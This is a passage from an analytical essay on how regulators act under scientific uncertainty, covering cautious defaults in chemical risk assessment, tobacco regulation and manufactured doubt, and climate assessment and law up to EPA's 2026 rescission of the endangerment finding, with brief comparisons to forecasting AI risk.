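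Caution also accumulates when an assessment combines several cautious choices. Suppose an estimate is the product of three independent quantities that are equally uncertain and lognormally distributed, as quantities that can't be negative often are. If an assessor uses a value for each that has only a 5% chance of being too low, the final estimate has only about a 0.2% chance of being too low, which may be more caution than anyone intended. But defaults can also understate a risk, because a factor of ten may not cover the most sensitive people, and a chemical that nobody has tested often gets no risk figure.

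As for hidden policy, Regulation's *The Peril of Risk Assessment* (1991) quotes William Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA in 1983, as saying that risk assessment must rest only on scientific evidence and consensus. The Red Book's committee thought this was impossible. Any way of filling a gap in the data involves a judgement about which mistake would be worse. Assuming a safe threshold without good evidence is as much a policy choice as assuming that risk rises in a straight line with dose. Written defaults at least let outsiders see the choice and argue against it, whereas an assessor who decides case by case may never have to reveal it.

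A cautious default also gives companies a reason to do research, since good data may earn them a looser limit. If regulators assumed that untested chemicals were safe, a company could only lose by testing its own.

The exaggeration matters most when someone uses a cautious figure for a purpose it wasn't made for. An upper bound works well for deciding whether a chemical needs a warning or a closer look, but using it as the p in a cost-benefit calculation makes a rule look better than it probably is. For that calculation, a regulator needs a central estimate and a range, with the default assumptions stated beside them.

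## How tobacco regulation settled who judges and who must prove

Several studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but Congress did not require a warning on cigarette packets until 1965 and did not make companies justify new tobacco products until 2009. Tobacco regulators soon had plenty of evidence, unlike chemical regulators, who usually have too little and so need default assumptions. But the tobacco industry had the money to make that evidence look incomplete.

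### "More research is needed"

In December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York to decide how to respond to the studies. They turned to John Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. Hill persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which funded scientists and publicised those who doubted that smoking caused disease. Alan Blum, a professor of family medicine, told the Cancer History Project that the industry responded to every new study by saying that more research was needed.

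That reply was hard to fault, because scientists nearly always want more research. The companies only had to keep the question open, not show that cigarettes were safe, and they could find some scientists with honest doubts to quote. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." The epidemiologist David Michaels adapted the phrase for the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), his book about other industries that used the same methods. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a few scientists, some of whom had worked with the tobacco industry, went on to dispute the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that sugar producers invented many of these methods before tobacco companies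 used them.

### The committee of 1964

In June 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, declared the government's position that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that a study group including members of the main cancer and heart organisations had already concluded the same "beyond a reasonable doubt". Two years later, a group of leading epidemiologists answered the call for more research by writing that a rule against assessing the evidence until the last piece was in would be new to science. Americans continued to smoke more each year despite these statements.

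In June 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a national commission on smoking, and he turned them down. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) traces his change of mind to a press conference in May 1962, where a reporter asked whether he agreed that smoking caused cancer and heart disease. Kennedy joked that the stock market was in enough difficulty already and promised an answer. Two weeks later the new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, announced that a committee of experts would review all the evidence.

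Terry let the interested parties help choose the advisory committee. The president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, and the scientific director of the industry's research committee met with health charities, the American Medical Association and federal agencies. They agreed to exclude anyone who had taken a strong public position on smoking or who would represent an organisation. They then compiled a list of 155 names, and each could strike anyone "for whatever reason". The list shrank only to 150, and Peter Hamill, the government doctor who managed the selection, said the tobacco representatives hadn't asked him to remove anybody. Hamill picked ten people from the list, and Terry and the White House approved them.

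The invented panel of ten experts shows how such a veto can help. Suppose opponents of the $6 billion rule strike the three highest estimates and supporters strike the three lowest. The remaining estimates are 2, 5, 5 and 10%. Any three of them average at least 4%, so the rule clears its 3% threshold whichever three experts testify. But if opponents struck the four highest and supporters struck nobody, the remaining six would average 2.3%, below the threshold. Terry doesn't seem to have limited the number of strikes, so a hostile participant could have skewed the list.

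Donald Shopland, who joined the committee's staff at eighteen, told the Cancer History Project that excluding people with public positions ruled out almost everyone who had done research on smoking. Many of the ten members smoked. The committee spent its first two meetings working out what to do. It eventually worked through some 7,000 articles, and more than 150 consultants assisted it.

Terry also asked the members to judge only how dangerous smoking was, leaving recommendations to a later stage, so they didn't have to weigh lung cancer against the livelihoods of tobacco farmers. Two decades later, the Red Book recommended the same separation of risk assessment from risk management for chemicals.

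### When a statistical link counts as a cause

Nobody could run an experiment that made people smoke for thirty years, so the committee had to decide when a statistical link is good enough evidence of a cause. Its members settled on five criteria during their work:

- Different studies, done in different ways, should find the same link.
- The link should be strong.
- It should be specific, with the exposure and the disease closely tied to each other.
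- The exposure should come before the disease.
- The link should fit with what scientists know about the disease.

The link between smoking and lung cancer met most of these criteria easily. Large studies of British doctors, American veterans and other American men had each found lung cancer roughly 10 to 15 times as common among smokers. The risk rose with the number of years people had smoked and fell after they quit. Specificity was harder to satisfy, since smokers also died more often from bronchitis and heart disease, but the committee didn't treat any single criterion as decisive.

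The criteria still left room for judgement. Walter Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, wrote a draft of the cancer chapter that in Shopland's view overemphasized inherited susceptibility. Leonard Schuman, an epidemiologist on the committee, took thirty days off work to rewrite it around the studies of smokers. Genes that made people likely both to smoke and to get cancer could explain why smokers got more of it, but not so easily why their risk fell when they stopped. With written criteria, a critic had to say which criterion the evidence failed to meet and could no longer just ask for more research.

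The committee also had to defend its independence from the government. When officials suddenly shortened its timetable in May 1963, its members threatened to resign together at a press conference. Terry published their report on Saturday, 11 January 1964, to limit its effect on the stock market. The committee estimated that average smokers were nine to ten times as likely as nonsmokers to develop lung cancer, and heavy smokers at least twenty times as likely.

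Cigarette consumption fell 15% over the next three months, but only 5% for the whole year. The share of Americans who believed that smoking caused cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968. Congress required warning labels in 1965 and later banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. Companies found it hard to call the panel biased after helping to set it up, and LeMaistre and colleagues report that the companies praised Terry's fairness.

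The committee's main finding nonetheless repeated what Burney had announced seven years earlier. The committee had more evidence than he did, but much of what it added was credibility. It also made a serious mistake in calling nicotine habit-forming rather than addictive. The member responsible for that question, a pharmacologist, had followed the World Health Organization's definition of addiction at the time, which was a bad one, and choosing impartial judges did not correct it.

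### Secondhand smoke and the 90% interval

When researchers began to find that smoking harmed nonsmokers too, the industry repeated its strategy of the 1950s, according to the European Environment Agency. In June 1986 The Times of London reported on a study that it said involved more than 12,000 people, under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger". Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the study had data on only 47 married nonsmokers with lung cancer. The study estimated that lung cancer was about 1.1 times as common in nonsmokers married to smokers, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

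A confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. An interval from 0.5 to 2.4 is compatible with a halved risk, no effect or a doubled risk. Reporting this study as evidence of safety was as wrong as reporting it as proof of harm would have been, but the industry's Tobacco Advisory Council quickly exploited it. The propagandist in Weatherall's model relies on small studies like this one.

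The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was assessing whether secondhand smoke caused lung cancer. Landman and Glantz (2009) found that political and administrative tactics designed by Philip Morris, which the company called "sand in the gears", delayed the assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992. When EPA formally issued the assessment in January 1993, it classified secondhand smoke as a known human carcinogen and estimated that the smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers.

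EPA's switch from the usual 95% confidence interval to a 90% one gave its opponents one of their best arguments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accused it of setting aside 19 of 30 studies and then lowering the confidence level until the rest "confessed". Schachtman Law's *EPA Post Hoc Statistical Tests* explains that the switch amounted to using a one-tailed test. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance of error at each end. If researchers only want to know whether smoke raises the risk, they can ignore the upper end, so their chance of wrongly finding an increase is still 5%. The choice is defensible for a substance so similar to what smokers inhale, but EPA should have made it before starting the analysis.

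The switch also mattered less than the argument about it suggests. From the eleven American studies, EPA calculated a relative risk of 1.19 for women married to smokers, with a 90% interval from 1.04 to 1.35. Such intervals are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, where a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way and a 95% interval extends 1.96. The standard error is therefore

(ln 1.35 − ln 1.04) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.079

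and the 95% interval runs from about 1.02 to 1.39. It is wider, but still above 1, so EPA would have found an increased risk either way. Nor had EPA simply ignored the other 19 studies. It analysed them by country and used the American ones for its estimate of American deaths. Critics had a better point when they objected that studies of married couples say little about smoke in restaurants and offices.

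### What two courts decided

Tobacco companies sued EPA in June 1993, and Judge William Osteen ruled for them in July 1998. According to *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (Widener, 2002), Osteen found that EPA had broken the law by leaving the tobacco industry off an advisory group that Congress had required to include industry representatives. He also agreed with the companies that the classification was arbitrary and that EPA hadn't followed its own guidelines. He thought EPA might well have reached a different conclusion if it had dealt with the industry's objections through such a group, and he struck out the first six chapters of the report.

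Carol Browner, who ran EPA, said Judge Osteen's decision rested on "procedural concerns regarding technical aspects" of the study (EPA's *PR Statement by Admin. Browner on Second Hand Tobacco Smoke* (1998)). This understated the ruling, since Osteen had also rejected EPA's scientific reasoning. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact* reported that many independent scientists had made similar complaints about the methods.

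In December 2002 an appeals court threw out Osteen's ruling without considering the science. Judge Widener wrote that Congress had allowed EPA only to research indoor air, not regulate it, so the report had no direct legal consequences and the companies could not challenge it in court. Each side can quote this case selectively and leave out the grounds for the reversal. A critic of smoking bans can truthfully say that a federal judge rejected EPA's science, and a supporter can truthfully say that a higher court overturned him.

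Later research settled the question better than either court did. According to *Biomarkers of Induced Active and Passive Smoking Damage*, more than 50 studies of lung cancer in people who never smoked have consistently found that marriage to a smoker raises the risk, by about 20% for women and 30% for men. The EPA had estimated 19% for women.

### Who paid the reviewers

A regulator who can't read every study may rely on review articles, which summarise the research on a question. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 and checked which authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

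| Authors | Reviews | Reviews that called passive smoking harmless | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to the tobacco industry | 31 | 29 | 94% |
| No known ties | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| All | 106 | 39 | 37% |

More than a third of the reviews found no harm, but the share falls to about one in eight when the 31 with industry ties are excluded. Most readers couldn't have excluded them, because three quarters of the reviews didn't disclose who had paid for them. Judging the reviews by their quality wouldn't have helped either, because Barnes and Bero found that quality did not predict a review's conclusion once they took the authors' ties into account.

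Authors with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to find passive smoking harmless. Of the authors with ties, 29 of 31 did, compared with 10 of 75 (13%) of the others. The British Medical Journal's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that those with ties were 88 times more likely, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for authors with ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, which falls to 88 after adjusting for other differences between the reviews.

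These results don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may have chosen reviewers who already doubted the danger. Either way, the regulator gets a distorted picture, so it has reason to ask about funding even when it has no reason to accuse the reviewer of dishonesty.

### Keeping the industry away from policy

The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, a treaty that came into force in 2005, goes much further than disclosure. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, to hold those meetings openly, and to refuse voluntary agreements with the companies. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that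 companies knew such agreements didn't work and promoted them partly to prevent binding rules.

Article 5.3 takes nearly the opposite approach to Terry's. In 1962 he needed a report the industry could not easily reject, and few outsiders knew what was in the companies' files. By 2005 those files were public, and governments had much less reason to treat the companies as honest participants in a scientific debate.

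An American expert panel's experience shows why governments might want such a rule. Around 2000, the FDA commissioned the Institute of Medicine to study supposedly less harmful tobacco products. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, Philip Morris argued that the panel should hear from everyone with a stake. The panel invited the companies, whose lawyers helped prepare their messages, and the companies were pleased with the report. Terry had also involved the industry, but mostly before his committee started work.

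The treaty's effect has been uneven. The United States signed but did not ratify it. *Conflicts of interest and the role of governments in tobacco control* reports that politicians in many countries still accept campaign money from the tobacco industry and that some move between government and the industry. Companies can also use conflict-of-interest rules against regulators. In 2014 a judge barred the FDA from relying on an advisory committee's report on menthol cigarettes, after two tobacco companies complained that some members had been paid to testify against the industry. An appeals court reversed this in 2016 because the companies hadn't shown that the appointments harmed them.

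### Proof of intent, after fifty years

In 1999 the Justice Department sued the main American cigarette companies under a racketeering law written to fight organised crime. It had to prove that the companies had knowingly deceived the public, and it relied largely on their internal documents, which had come out through earlier lawsuits and whistleblowers.

Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, ruled against the tobacco companies after a nine-month trial. The judge found that they had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny a link between smoking and disease that their own documents recognised. Over more than fifty years, she wrote, they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that the government had failed to prove some of its claims, including that the companies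 deliberately chose not to sell less hazardous cigarettes.

Kessler also found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, so by her account the campaign's first ten years don't quite count as manufactured doubt. The study group of 1957 would have disagreed with her about the date. But the companies' deceit doesn't depend on the date, because a company misleads people when it publicly denies what it privately accepts, even if outside scientists are still arguing.

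The judgment came far too late as a way of protecting smokers. An appeals court had already limited the penalties the judge could impose. She ordered the companies to keep publishing internal documents from lawsuits for 15 years and to give the government marketing data for ten, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). She also barred them from re-creating the research and lobbying bodies that a 1998 settlement with the states had dissolved, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes. The two sides were still litigating the case in 2016. A regulator who waits for proof that a company is acting in bad faith may wait decades.

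### Making companies prove their case

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it the power. Congress did so in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product must first show the FDA that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" (U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2024)).

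FDA applies this test to the population as a whole, counting both smokers who might quit and nonsmokers who might start. Suppose a sweet-flavoured e-cigarette would lead 100,000 smokers to switch and 300,000 teenagers to take up nicotine. It would improve public health only if the benefit per smoker who switched was more than three times the harm per teenager who started. If nobody knows those numbers, the company can't sell the product. Saying that more research was needed helped to protect cigarette companies in 1954, but FDA now treats that need as a reason to refuse an application.

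The test has sharply limited legal sales. The law firm Wiggin reports that more than 500 companies applied to sell 6.5 million e-cigarette products. By January 2025 FDA had authorised 34, all tobacco or menthol flavoured, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to ECigarette Regulation*.

Many of the rejected companies sued. In one case, a federal appeals court sided with companies that accused FDA of changing what evidence it would accept. FDA had turned them down for failing to show that sweet flavours helped smokers more than tobacco flavours did. It had also not considered their marketing plans for keeping the products away from teenagers, after telling applicants that such plans were important. On 2 April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the appeals court had been wrong to set aside the refusals (SCOTUSblog's *Food and Drug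 Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*). The Court found FDA's decisions consistent enough with its earlier guidance, but sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider whether ignoring the marketing plans had made any difference.

The ruling left the burden of proof with the companies, but the dispute exposed a weakness in the test. "Appropriate for the protection of the public health" doesn't specify which studies a company should run, so FDA had to work that out while applications were coming in. Justice Sonia Sotomayor saw this as reasonable flexibility, according to SCOTUSblog, but a company that had already paid for the wrong study might disagree. In a second case that year, the Court decided that shops selling e-cigarettes could also challenge refusals. A manufacturer can now choose judges who seem more sympathetic, much as it might choose which experts to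 quote, by joining with a shop in their part of the country.

A larger gap in the law is that cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 don't have to pass the test, and Congress forbade FDA to ban cigarettes altogether. The burden of proof therefore falls on newer products, some of which are probably much less harmful than the cigarettes that kill most smokers. Shops also kept selling many e-cigarettes that FDA had never authorised. Congress could have avoided exempting existing cigarettes only by applying the test to them in the 1950s, before tens of millions of people depended on them, or by being willing to take them off the market later.

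### Evidence that converged

Tobacco researchers settled their main questions because smokers kept dying and epidemiologists could count the deaths. The 1957 study group had 16 studies to consider, and the 1964 committee had thousands of articles. The growing research supported the same answer more and more clearly, and much of the remaining public doubt came from people the industry paid or promoted.

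Forecasts of AI catastrophe haven't converged in this way, and most of their sceptics aren't paid to doubt them. A committee of impartial people could read everything on the subject and still disagree as widely as the participants in the 2024 study did. It would also be hard to recruit, since a rule excluding anyone who had taken a public position would rule out Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Li. If someone repeated Barnes and Bero's comparison for AI and found that researchers with industry funding gave lower estimates of the risk, that would be a good reason to demand disclosure of funding, but it wouldn't show which group's estimates were more accurate.

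Some narrower questions about AI are more like the question of whether smoking causes cancer, because researchers can test them repeatedly. For example, they can test whether a particular model helps untrained people plan a biological attack, or whether a safeguard stops it from helping. If the results converged and a company kept paying people to dispute them, it would be fair to accuse that company of manufacturing doubt.

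## How climate policy acts without full certainty

Climate scientists agree that greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet, but they still disagree about how high the seas will rise and how much damage will follow. Governments responded by setting up a body to summarise all the research, so that nobody has to rely on studies chosen by lobbyists, and by writing laws that allow officials to act before scientists are certain. In 2025 the American government challenged both approaches. It commissioned a rival summary from five scientists and, when that ran into trouble, relied instead on legal arguments it had made alongside the scientific ones.

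### How the IPCC writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, summarises published research for its member governments and does no research itself. The governments first agree on an outline for a report. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected bureau then nominate authors, and the bureau chooses among them, as Hicks and Ward explain. The bureau looks for expertise but also wants a spread of countries and some people who have never worked on an IPCC report.

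According to *Order of Scientific Assessment*, each government approves its own country's list of nominees, so it could leave out a scientist whose views it disliked. It can't fill a writing team with its favourites, though, because most of the places go to people from other countries.

Experts comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and experts and governments comment on the second. For the fifth assessment, which began to appear in 2013, about 2,000 reviewers sent over 140,000 comments (Union of Concerned Scientists, *The IPCC*). The IPCC appoints Review Editors for each chapter to make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine scientific controversies (IPCC, 2024). The comments and the authors' answers then become public (Live Science, *How are IPCC reports written?*).

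A scientist who thinks an IPCC draft overlooks an important paper can name it in a review comment and get a written answer. Almost anyone can register as a reviewer by declaring their own expertise, so the IPCC (2024) warns that serving as one is not a qualification. The warning is useful because "expert reviewer for the IPCC" sounds like a qualification at a public hearing.

Finally, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until everyone agrees on the wording. They accept the much longer chapters behind it without discussing each line (IPCC, 2024). *Politics of Approval* describes the session as governments' last chance to emphasize or downplay a finding. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia all weakened the March 2023 summary. But the summary has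 to match the chapters, and a government will find it awkward to reject a text that its own delegates approved.

### Fixed words for uncertainty

IPCC authors follow common guidance on uncertainty, which the IPCC (2018) lists as an addendum to its procedures. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, depending on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can also estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings:

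| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These words are harder to misunderstand than a warning such as Jacob Coxon's that AI "could kill us all", but readers still misread them. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%, and that printing the numbers beside the words helped.

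The scales make it harder to pass off a single study as the state of knowledge. One surprising result usually counts as limited evidence, so it can be mentioned but will seldom be given high confidence. A lobbyist can still quote the study to a committee, but the committee's staff can check how it compares with the rest of the research.

This protection has failed at least once. In 2007 an IPCC report stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim its authors took from an environmental group's report. Reviewers questioned the passage, but the authors did not properly address their comments, and the IPCC admitted the mistake only in 2010. The IPCC (2018) procedures now include an annex on which sources authors may use and a protocol for handling errors.

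People can also quote selectively from the IPCC. Campaigners have often presented results for the highest-emission scenario as what will happen without new policies, although the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in 2020 that this scenario was becoming less plausible. Someone who wants to play down the danger can do the same with the lowest-emission scenario, or describe the top of a "likely" range as the worst case, even though such a range may leave out up to a third of the probability.

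### What caution left out about ice sheets

In 2001 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 9 to 88 cm by 2100. In 2007 it projected 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The 2007 range left out any future speeding up of the ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the published models could not yet simulate it well. The IPCC stated this beside the projections, but 59 cm was much easier to quote than the explanation, and a reader who compared only the upper figures might have thought that the danger had shrunk by a third.

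In 2013 the IPCC added an estimate of faster ice flow, which raised the top of its likely range for sea-level rise to 98 cm. It still said little about less likely but more dangerous outcomes. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and his colleagues estimated these using structured elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining numerical judgements from experts. They asked 22 ice-sheet specialists for probabilities and combined the answers with estimates of other causes of sea-level rise. For a world that warms by 5°C by 2100, their median estimate was a rise of 111 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 238 cm.

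The IPCC used these judgements in its 2021 report but kept them separate from its main projection. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm and added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres. An engineer designing a flood barrier needs to know about that possibility, but for many years the IPCC had no good way to express it. Waiting for published models kept speculation out of its reports, but also made the upper end of the risk look smaller than many specialists thought.

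IPCC assessments take five to seven years, and authors can't use research that appears after a cut-off date. The delay does limited harm in climate science, where conclusions change slowly. It would matter much more in a field such as AI, where most of a report's evidence could be out of date by the time governments approved it.

### Laws that do not wait for proof

Scientific assessments describe what is known, but governments also need a rule for deciding how much knowledge is enough to act on. Article 3.3 of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change provides that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone precautionary measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. It adds that these measures should be cost-effective.

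Article 3.3 is a mild version of the precautionary principle. A stricter version would forbid an activity until someone proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strict version is unworkable because precautions also carry risks, so applying it consistently would forbid them too. Article 3.3 avoids this problem by ruling out only one argument for delay. It leaves governments to decide how probable a threat must be and how much to spend on it, so a government can comply and still do very little. It also binds only countries that stay in the treaty, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave both the convention and the IPCC.

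The US Clean Air Act is a decision rule because it requires EPA to act once the evidence reaches a set threshold. EPA must set standards for vehicle emissions that contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). Makers of lead additives for petrol had argued that EPA could not act without proof of actual harm. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1976, and Congress adopted the "reasonably be anticipated" wording in 1977 to write the court's more cautious approach into the law.

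EPA nevertheless cited uncertainty about the causes of warming as one reason not to regulate greenhouse gases. Environmental groups had asked it in 1999 to set standards for vehicles, and it refused in 2003, according to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation*. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Act. EPA then had to find that they endangered people, find that they didn't, or explain why it couldn't decide. To justify inaction by uncertainty, it had to state that the uncertainty was too profound for any reasoned judgement.

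The ruling required EPA to justify waiting, which nobody had to do when California's governor vetoed SB 1047. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) correctly points out that the Court never required a finding of danger and never reviewed the one EPA later made.

In December 2009, EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. For the science, it relied mainly on assessments by the IPCC, the US Global Change Research Program and the National Research Council. Industry groups and several states sued, arguing that EPA had handed its judgement to these bodies. The appeals court disagreed in 2012, writing that EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" whenever it faced a scientific question. Another challenge failed in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review the finding either time.

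### Five scientists chosen by one official

The endangerment finding rested on several large assessments, so opponents could not undermine it with one contrary study. A rival assessment would be more useful to them, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright commissioned one. In early 2025 he hand-picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Around the same time, the White House dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment.

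The group's report came out in July 2025, on the day EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding. *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission*, from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, recounts that EPA used the report to argue that the 2009 assumptions had been "unduly pessimistic".

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one climate scientist in twenty shared the group's outlook. Five scientists chosen at random would all share it about once in 3.2 million draws (0.05⁵), while an official who chooses the panel himself only needs to know of five who do. Such a panel can show that some informed people hold the view, but its unanimity is not evidence of how many others do.

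Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp brought together more than 85 climate scientists, who published a reply of over 400 pages accusing the group of misrepresenting research and choosing evidence to suit its conclusions. The National Academies reviewed the evidence separately and reported in September 2025 that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the case for it had since grown stronger.

Some of the group's points were sound. IPCC authors had also concluded that some recent models warm too fast, and Hausfather and Peters had made the same complaint about relying on the highest-emission scenario. But true points can mislead when someone presents them selectively, as in the model of Weatherall and colleagues.

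The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how Wright set up the panel. A 1972 law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act, is meant to stop secret or biased outsiders from influencing federal decisions, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump’s climate agenda*. The government argued that the law did not apply to the group, but Judge William Young ruled on 30 January 2026 that it did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* reports that he found the five members had given substantive policy advice rather than only exchanged facts. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program lists violations of the law's requirements on open meetings,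 open records and fair balance.

The victory had limited direct effect. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records that Judge Young thought the government had remedied the secrecy by releasing the panel's records. He also dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law. The case was about how Wright had assembled the panel, so he did not have to decide whether its conclusions were correct.

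### How far the rescission rests on law

On 12 February 2026, EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. President Trump called climate change "a giant scam" the same day, according to *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026). The rule itself did not make that claim, and EPA had deleted the sections that accused climate scientists of exaggerating the danger. *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) describes what remained as a battery of legal arguments.

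In EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency gives three main grounds and maintains that each would be enough by itself:

| Ground | Does it depend on climate science? |
|---|---|
| "Air pollution" in the Act means pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure | No |
| Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide a question this important, and did not | No |
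| Vehicle standards are futile because they would barely affect the climate | Yes, on models and on what counts as a negligible effect |

EPA said it did not rely on the Energy Department report for any part of the decision, citing commenters' concerns. It also called the National Academies' review irrelevant to its legal grounds. It made no new scientific finding, though it said its administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 finding. The decision therefore doesn't support an opponent of climate policy who claims that EPA found the 2009 science wrong, or a supporter who claims that EPA reaffirmed it.

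The Harvard lawyers think EPA probably dropped the scientific argument because the scientists' replies and the ruling on the panel had made it legally risky. e-mc2.gr's *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* quotes a similar view from Dessler, who was not neutral because he had helped lead the replies. EPA says it had no authority to settle the scientific questions once it had concluded that the Act did not cover global climate change. Dropping the argument also saved EPA a great deal of work, because it had received about 572,000 written comments and reasoned that it did not have to answer those about the dropped argument.

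The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* argues that many of EPA's supposedly legal points still rely entirely on disputing basic climate science. This goes too far for the first two grounds, since a judge could accept everything the IPCC has published and still think Congress had only local pollution in mind. It is a fairer criticism of the futility argument.

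EPA estimated what would happen if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases. The world would be about 0.013°C cooler in 2050 and 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than otherwise, and seas would be 1.4 cm lower in 2100. The actual standards would achieve perhaps half as much, because they apply only to new vehicles and do not eliminate emissions. EPA called these effects too small to matter, and noted that measured global temperature had varied by 0.14°C between 2016 and 2025, nearly four times the estimated effect in 2100.

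That comparison shows that the benefit would be hard to detect, not that it would be worthless. A chemical's cancer risk can likewise matter even if it is too small for an animal experiment to detect, and a very small change in temperature affects the whole world for a long time.

The argument that controlling one source alone would be futile could also excuse almost any polluter. In 2009 EPA put the vehicles' share of global greenhouse gas emissions at 4.3%. If 23 sources of that size produced all the world's emissions, the argument would apply to every one of them. EPA considered this in 2009 and concluded that "contributors must do their part". It now reads the Act as giving it no power to reason that way. Whether the Act gives it that power is a real legal question, but the decision that 0.037°C is negligible is a judgement about harm and cost.

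Several groups of challengers have also asked EPA to reconsider because it did some of its technical analysis after public comment had closed. The federal appeals court in Washington refused on 5 October 2026 to suspend the rule during the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. It also refused to pause the case while EPA considered those requests. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reported that the case was still pending on 19 November. The rescission is therefore in force, but no court has ruled on whether it is lawful.

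Opponents are separately challenging the EPA's partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* suggests the agency is preparing to give up climate regulation altogether.

If the courts accept EPA's main reading of the Act, later administrations will not be able to use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases unless Congress changes the law. A rescission based on scientific doubt would have been easier to reverse, since a new administration could have made a new finding. EPA wrote that its conclusion holds "irrespective of how ongoing scientific debates are ultimately resolved", so neither selective quoting nor new evidence can change it. The rules about evidence helped remove a one-sided report from the government's case, but they couldn't protect the policy from a legal argument that needed no evidence about the climate.

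### Putting a price on a tonne of carbon

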